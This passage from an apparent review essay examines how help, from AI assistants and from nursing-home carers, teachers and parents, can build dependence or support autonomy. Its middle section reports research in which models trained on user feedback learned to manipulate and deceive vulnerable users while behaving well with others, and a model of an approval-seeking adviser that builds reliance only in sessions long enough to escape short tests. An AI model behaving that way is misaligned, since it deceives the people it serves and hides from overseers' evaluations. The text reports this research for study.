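Two other studies point to the same gap between assisted and unaided results. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI helped people score higher in a game but gave them no reliable advantage once it was removed. Those who did best with it tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people), possibly because weaker players relied on it more. People who had used the AI nevertheless rated their unaided success higher than people who had never had it did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that scores on logic puzzles solved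 with AI overestimated how well the same people would do without it.

There is less evidence about skills that people already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes during the same period could have contributed to the fall.

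Assistance can also leave people more capable. In a randomized experiment with university students, Reyes found that access to AI improved learning and that the gains lasted at least a week. At that point, students also wrote better essays unaided, especially those who had asked the AI to explain concepts instead of generating text. They had spent less time drafting and more time reading.

Records of ordinary use can't show which of these outcomes is more common. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these records include the tasks people bring and the output they receive, but not what those people could do alone. Fan proposes linking the records, with users' consent, to separate tests of ability.

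### Conversations in which people hand over judgement

Conversation records can show people asking an assistant to decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. A language model rated each conversation, so the researchers did not read the originals.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This differs from empowerment measured in bits, as channel capacity. Someone who sends a partner an AI-written message word for word could still have written anything else, so their channel capacity is unchanged, even though the AI chose the words. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment under this definition only if the person needs that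 skill to see clearly or act on their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. In some conversations, users asked 50 or 100 times what to say to a romantic interest and received complete scripts, including how many hours to wait before sending them.

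These rates describe the potential for harm, and signs of actual harm were even rarer. About 0.048 percent of conversations showed a user adopting a false belief, and 0.018 percent showed one acting against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report regret. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone became less able to make their own decisions.

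### How a reward for approval can build reliance

None of this shows that developers rewarded Claude for influence, but rewarding approval could encourage some of the same behaviour. Companies commonly train assistants on human ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were lower where users had visibly acted against their values, but higher where they had adopted a false belief.

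The researchers tested one such reward, a preference model, which is a program that predicts which replies people will favour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

Training a language model directly on users' reactions can teach it to manipulate and deceive them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

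Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out when an adviser that wants approval has reason to build reliance. In his model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message m changes this probability:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + c(m)(1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and c(m) is how strongly the message builds it. If someone initially follows advice 10 percent of the time, with δ = 0.05 and c = 0.2 for every message, they follow it 27.5 percent of the time after one message and eventually level off at 80 percent.

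The benefit of building reliance comes later, so an adviser gains from it only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A developer who tested only short sessions would see nothing wrong. Inspecting each piece of advice might not help, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway.

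Resetting the interaction's memory often enough removes the incentive, and a fixed cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. Oberman's example is a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a different route. Students who ask a chatbot to explain a concept and then write the essay themselves are more like this driver than one who follows every recommended turn.

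## Help that supports autonomy and help that creates dependence among people

In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), Avorn and Langer tested how help with a task affected people's ability to do it alone. They randomly divided 72 nursing home residents into three groups and gave them a simple jigsaw puzzle. One group practised with someone who helped them place the pieces, another practised with someone who only encouraged them, and a comparison group had neither. When the residents later worked on the puzzle alone, those who had received only encouragement had improved, while those who had received direct help did worse than before.

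People who place fewer pieces themselves get less practice, which would explain a smaller improvement but not why they got worse. The help may have led them to think they couldn't manage the puzzle, so they gave up sooner, as some adults did after an AI assistant had solved their practice problems. The experiment covered one unfamiliar task over a short time, so it doesn't show that help with washing or dressing has the same effect.

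### Plants, choices and a corrected death rate

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, gave nursing home residents more to decide. They suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that their condition was reversible.

The administrator of a Connecticut nursing home held a meeting on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, she stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves. They were free to make choices, and each looked after a plant. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. The staff made the decisions and looked after the residents' plants.

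The fourth-floor residents became more alert and active than those on the second floor, and their sense of well-being improved. According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, their average happiness rating rose from 6.31 a week before the meetings to 6.65 three weeks after, while the second floor's fell from 5.99 to 5.84. These figures cover 45 people, about half the number the researchers had hoped to include.

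The researchers chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned one to each treatment. But with only one floor per treatment, anything else that changed on either floor during those weeks, such as a friendlier nurse arriving, would look like an effect of the choices and plants. The experiment also can't separate the effect of having choices from the effect of the administrator's speech.

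Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months and reported that the benefits had lasted. They also found that 7 of 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the second. The difference in deaths became the best-known result, but the original test of it contained an error. Hall's *Hotels and houseplants* quotes the published correction, which lowered the test's z-score from 3.14 to 1.73. If the treatment had no effect, chance alone would produce a z-score as large as 3.14 about once in 600 experiments, and one as large as 1.73 about once in 12.

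Hall goes further than the correction and concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 32 fewer deaths per hundred residents to 2 more, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or none. The interval would be wider if it accounted for residents being assigned by floor. The psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the study and only six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in the trade publication McKnight's.

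A later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, gave 14 residents a similar message and real opportunities to exercise control, while 14 others heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group reported higher competence and self-esteem. This supports the short-term effect on how residents feel, but 28 people are too few for a firm conclusion. The experiment also provides no evidence about how long residents live.

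### When the visitors stopped coming

Schulz (1976) gave some residents of a retirement home control over visits from students, which the researchers could later take away. He randomly assigned 40 residents to four groups. Residents in one group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. Those in another had no say but knew the schedule in advance. The third group received visits without notice, and the fourth received none.

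The residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health, activity and mood than those in the last two groups. The residents who only knew the schedule also did better than those two groups, and Schulz found no significant difference between them and the residents who controlled the visits.

Residents who only knew the visiting schedule had no control over when a student would appear, unlike those who chose the times, but knowing it gave them more control over what they got out of a visit. Someone who knows that a visitor is coming at three can rest in the morning, save some news and be back from the garden in time. Similarly, when two agents pushed the same cart around a ring, an agent that knew the other's push in advance had as much control as if it had been pushing alone.

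The students eventually stopped visiting. Schulz and Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents two to three and a half years later and found no lasting benefit. The two groups that had gained from the visits had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed fairly stable.

This comes close to induced dependence, because the residents could control the visits, or plan around them, only as long as the students kept coming. On the fourth floor in Connecticut, residents could keep their plants and go on making everyday decisions after the researchers left. That may be why the benefits seemed to last in Connecticut but not in Schulz's study, although Schulz's groups had only about ten people each, so a few illnesses could have changed the result considerably.

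### How ordinary care can produce dependence

The psychologist Margret Baltes wanted to know what nursing home staff did on ordinary days, when no experimenter was giving or withholding help on purpose. Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, observed 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days and recorded what each person did, in order. For example, a resident might wash her own face or wait for someone to do it, and a carer might praise her for managing or take the cloth out of her hand.

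They recorded 563 actions by residents and 865 by staff. Residents acted independently more often than in any other way, but staff most often supported dependence. Staff usually responded to dependent behaviour by supporting it, and even when a resident had just done something alone, they supported dependence more often than independence.

Baltes and others then observed 40 residents during three 14-day periods, three months apart. In this replication, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, dependent self-care reliably brought support, while independent self-care brought no consistent response from anyone. The pattern was much the same for men and women, for healthier and sicker residents, and for newcomers and long-term residents. Staff in the first study had often taken over when a resident acted independently, while staff in the second mostly ignored it.

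Help can make a care home resident dependent even when nobody intends it. Suppose a woman takes 11 minutes to get dressed, and her carer, who has to bring a whole corridor of residents to breakfast, can wait up to 12. After a week in bed with flu she needs 13 minutes, so the carer dresses her. Suppose also that she gets 2 percent slower each morning that someone else dresses her and 2 percent faster each morning that she dresses herself. After 30 mornings of help, she would need almost 24 minutes. A new carer would correctly conclude that she cannot dress herself in time for breakfast.

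If the first carer had let her finish, she would have needed less than 12 minutes by the fifth morning. The carer would have gone over the limit by a total of about two and a half minutes over four mornings. These rates are invented, and real recovery is less regular. But a carer who considers only today's breakfast always does better by helping, because the harm of helping appears only over a longer period.

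Attention from staff can make residents dependent faster. In a busy care home, morning care may be the longest conversation a resident has all day. If she gets company nine times in ten when she struggles with her buttons, and one time in ten when she manages them, her choice between the two can carry up to 0.53 bits of information about whether she has company. She gains that control by giving up some control over dressing. Baltes therefore distinguished learned dependence, in which acting dependent gets residents company, from learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because nothing they do makes a difference.

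Observations like these can't prove that the staff's responses caused the dependence. Barton and colleagues could point to earlier findings that residents' behaviour changed with its consequences, but they also had to explain why residents kept doing so much for themselves without encouragement from staff. They suggested that the activity was rewarding in itself or that other people encouraged it. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a recent review, still treats Baltes's later work with Hans-Werner Wahl as strong evidence that carers can create a need for help by assuming it exists.

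Carers may not notice when their help creates dependence. In *Do nursing staff encourage functional activity among nursing home residents?*, 368 nursing staff rated their own behaviour, and 66 to 86 percent, depending on the self-care activity, said they always or almost always encouraged residents to take part. Observers who watched 2,766 episodes of morning care in American nursing homes found that staff offered a choice in only 18 percent. The two studies covered different homes, and encouraging someone to wash is not the same as asking when they would like to, but the gap is large enough that a home shouldn't rely on its staff's own account.

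### Trials of care that leaves more to the person

If routine help can make people dependent, a different routine should leave them more capable. An American teaching hospital tested this by randomly assigning 651 patients aged 70 or over to usual care or to a unit designed to keep them independent. The unit had handrails, uncluttered hallways and large clocks. Its staff followed protocols for preventing disability, planned early for patients' return home and reviewed medicines and procedures that might do harm.

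After their stay, 14 percent of the unit's patients went to long-term care institutions, compared with 22 percent of those who had received usual care. Among patients who went home, about 10 percent of each group entered such an institution within the next three months, so the unit does not seem to have just postponed the move. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from letting patients do more for themselves, because better prescriptions may also have kept some frail patients out of institutions.

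*Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls* reports a less encouraging result from a larger trial of 682 residents of 41 care homes, with an average age of 84. Some homes introduced a programme of activities based on residents' everyday movements, while residents of the other homes received social visits. Overall, the programme made no difference. Residents with normal cognition may have kept more of their physical abilities, but among those with cognitive impairment, the programme was associated with more depression.

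Because the comparison group also had visits, this trial could separate the effect of the activity from the effect of the attention that came with it. These effects are hard to tell apart in the earlier experiments. Langer and Rodin's fourth-floor residents heard a speech about how capable they were, and Avorn and Langer's most successful group had someone encouraging them. Some of the apparent benefit of control may therefore have come from company or encouragement.

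The trial also weakens the case for simply withdrawing help. Baltes's evidence suggests that a resident who stopped receiving help with dressing might lose the conversation that came with it. A carer could instead stay and talk while the resident does the buttons. This takes the carer's time, but the resident can have company without needing help.

### Autonomy without independence

So far, the experiments have mostly measured whether people do things for themselves, whereas self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is about whether they do things willingly. In this theory, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties to others), and an action is autonomous if the person endorses it as their own.

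Ahn, Ratelle and Mageau (2025) distinguish between autonomy-supportive and controlling parents. *Autonomy-supportive* parents encourage a child to act, think and feel in line with the child's own values and interests. *Controlling* parents pressure and dominate the child, with little regard for how the child sees things. With homework, an autonomy-supportive parent might ask which subject the child wants to start with and explain why the dull one matters, while a controlling parent might threaten to cancel the child's weekend plans. Many parents do both, and Ahn and colleagues study how children fare when parents combine the two.

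Independence means managing without others' help, which a person may or may not want to do. A man who asks a carer to button his shirt so that he has energy left for lunch with his daughter depends on help but acts autonomously. If the carer refuses because the care home has a policy of promoting independence, he is pressured into buttoning it himself.

Studies of care homes support this distinction. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* found that residents who experienced more autonomy had greater well-being and were more ready to rely on staff, with the second link particularly strong. It suggests that people who accept their limits can ask for help without feeling diminished, while those who are ashamed of them ask for less. A home that judged its success by how seldom residents asked for help could therefore make them less autonomous.

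Autonomy support is also different from leaving people without guidance. Teachers provide *structure* when they set clear expectations and explain how to meet them. The opposite of structure is chaos, not control. *The Effects of a Web-Based Need-Supportive Intervention for Physical Education Teachers* points out that supporting pupils' autonomy does not mean giving up discipline or withdrawing from the lesson.

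### What happens when teachers change

*Development of competencies in secondary education* reports a school intervention that measured these teaching styles separately. The table shows average ratings before and after, with the change in brackets, measured in standard deviations.

| Rating | Intervention group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' autonomy support | 4.49 → 4.93 (0.38) | 4.66 → 4.84 (0.15) |
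| Teachers' structure | 5.06 → 5.26 (0.21) | 5.19 → 5.26 (0.09) |
| Chaos in teaching | 2.68 → 2.86 (0.15) | 2.90 → 3.44 (0.46) |
| Students' sense of autonomy | 3.65 → 3.97 (0.41) | 3.50 → 3.56 (0.06) |
| Students' own motivation | 5.11 → 5.61 (0.49) | 5.07 → 5.06 (0) |
| Students' competences | 5.16 → 5.72 (0.52) | 5.38 → 5.30 (−0.07) |

Autonomy support increased without any loss of structure, and students' motivation and competences improved by about half a standard deviation. But the control group began with higher competences, so part of the other group's gain may reflect catching up.

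*Pedagogical models application in physical education on motivational variables* combines many studies of teaching models in physical education. On average, the models raised students' autonomous motivation by 0.65 standard deviations and their sense of autonomy by 0.31. The results varied so widely that a new study of autonomous motivation could plausibly find anything from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 1.58, and the review rates the certainty of its evidence as low or very low. Teachers can probably increase students' motivation with these models, but a school that tries them can't count on the average effect.

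### What parents' control can and can't explain

There is much more data on parents, nearly all of it correlational. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 datasets covering 126,423 people. Children of more autonomy-supportive parents tended to have greater well-being, with a correlation of 0.30. At that correlation, about 60 percent of children whose parents were in the more supportive half would be in the happier half of children, compared with 40 percent of the rest.

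A correlation between autonomy support and children's well-being can arise in several ways. Parents find it easier to trust a cheerful, sensible child with decisions, so the child's well-being may come first. Unhappy children may also describe their parents as more controlling than an observer would. Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024), in *Need Support and Need Thwarting*, reviewed 637 samples of students and found that parents and teachers who were doing well came across as more supportive. Anything that makes life easier for a whole family could therefore raise both measures.

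Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) found that some effects of support were smaller when researchers waited longer between measuring the support and measuring the outcome. This could be because a good mood inflates both answers when people give them on the same day, though a real effect might also fade. They also found that supporting people's competence and relationships predicted how well their needs were met, beyond what autonomy support predicted, so a helper who only offers choices is probably leaving out other useful support.

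The evidence does not favour a strong version of the claim, made by some critics of the theory, that autonomy is a Western preference. Bradshaw and colleagues found that autonomy support was beneficial and psychological control harmful across regions, in individualist and less individualist countries, and at different levels of cultural hierarchy. The meta-analysis of care home residents also found consistent results across countries.

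Bradshaw and colleagues accept that autonomy may look different in different groups, and that the best way to support it may vary. If autonomy means endorsing what one does, a daughter who lets her parents choose her school because she trusts their judgement may be acting autonomously. A parent who insisted that she decide for herself would increase her options but might also increase the pressure on her.

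### Help and status

Even welcome help can be uncomfortable to receive. Older adults interviewed for *Exploring the impact of social network change* felt dependent when helpers entered their lives. They tried to reciprocate by paying for a driver's fuel, returning favours or expressing their thanks. Visiting nurses were not very aware of this discomfort. *Reciprocity*, a review of relationships in old age, describes how the need for help and the need for independence both grow as people become frailer.

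The social psychologist Arie Nadler argued that the discomfort of receiving help can reflect a real difference in power. He distinguished *dependency-oriented* help, which gives someone a complete solution, from *autonomy-oriented* help, which gives them the tools or knowledge to solve the problem themselves. People who receive only solutions have to ask for help again with the next problem. A higher-status group can therefore protect its position by giving dependency-oriented help.

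Nadler and Halabi (2006) tested this from the recipients' side. Members of a lower-status group were less open to help from the higher-status group when they believed the difference in status could change. Those who identified strongly with their own group were especially reluctant to seek dependency-oriented help, which provides a complete solution. This suggests that they cared about more than solving the immediate problem.

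In *Defensive Helping* (2009), Nadler, Harpaz-Gorodeisky and Ben-David found that people who identified strongly with their group gave more help to another group when its achievements threatened their own group's standing. Someone responding only to need would tend to give less help in that case, because a group that is catching up presumably needs less help than one falling behind.

Part of Nadler's distinction closely matches the difference between the influence and empowering objectives. Suppose a pupil can pass a test only if a tutor provides the answers. The tutor's decision then carries up to 1 bit of information about whether the pupil passes. Once the pupil has learned the method, the tutor's decision carries none, and the pupil controls the result. A tutor who wanted to keep that influence would go on giving answers instead of teaching the method, much as an agent that seeks influence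 would keep control of a door rather than leave it open permanently.

But status also depends on how the two groups appear to each other and to everyone else, which channel capacity does not measure. The kind of help given also does not reveal the motive behind it. The carers in Baltes's studies gave dependency-oriented help every morning, probably to get people ready for breakfast at eight. They did not need anyone to remain dependent, unlike the dungeon adversary that healed its captive.

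### Two forks or four

*The group home as moral laboratory*, a study based on researchers' time in Dutch group homes for people with intellectual disabilities, describes a support worker shopping with a resident, Erdem. She asks him how many forks he wants to buy, and he says two. She suggests four, in case he has visitors. He repeats that he wants two, and after a brief hesitation she buys four.

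With four forks, Erdem can do everything he could do with two and also feed two more guests. An assistant that maximized his empowerment would therefore agree with the support worker, at least if he had room for the extra forks. By the standards of self-determination theory, though, she overrode a decision that was his to make while trying to make him more independent.

The measures can also fail to detect pressure. Two children might both do their homework every evening, one because the subject interests her and the other to avoid being shouted at. Both could close the book, so they have the same empowerment over whether the homework gets done. Their effective empowerment is also the same, at zero, because neither ever does anything else. If the parent stopped shouting, neither figure might change until the second child first skipped an evening. A researcher could tell the children apart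 only by asking them or by watching what they do when nobody is checking.

Care home residents who report more autonomy after a speech about responsibility may have no more options than before, and they may be worse off later if they discover that the choices were not real. Perceived autonomy and the number of states a resident can reach are both worth measuring, because neither can substitute for the other.

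In *Aged care residents' prioritization of care*, residents ranked the parts of their care. They often gave high priority to things they couldn't do alone, such as showering, and low priority to things they could. They wanted direct help where they needed it, and to keep what independence they could. One explained that even in a care home "you can close the bloomin' door and do what you like". Being able to open or close a door is worth a single bit of empowerment, but the resident called this kind of independence "tremendously important".
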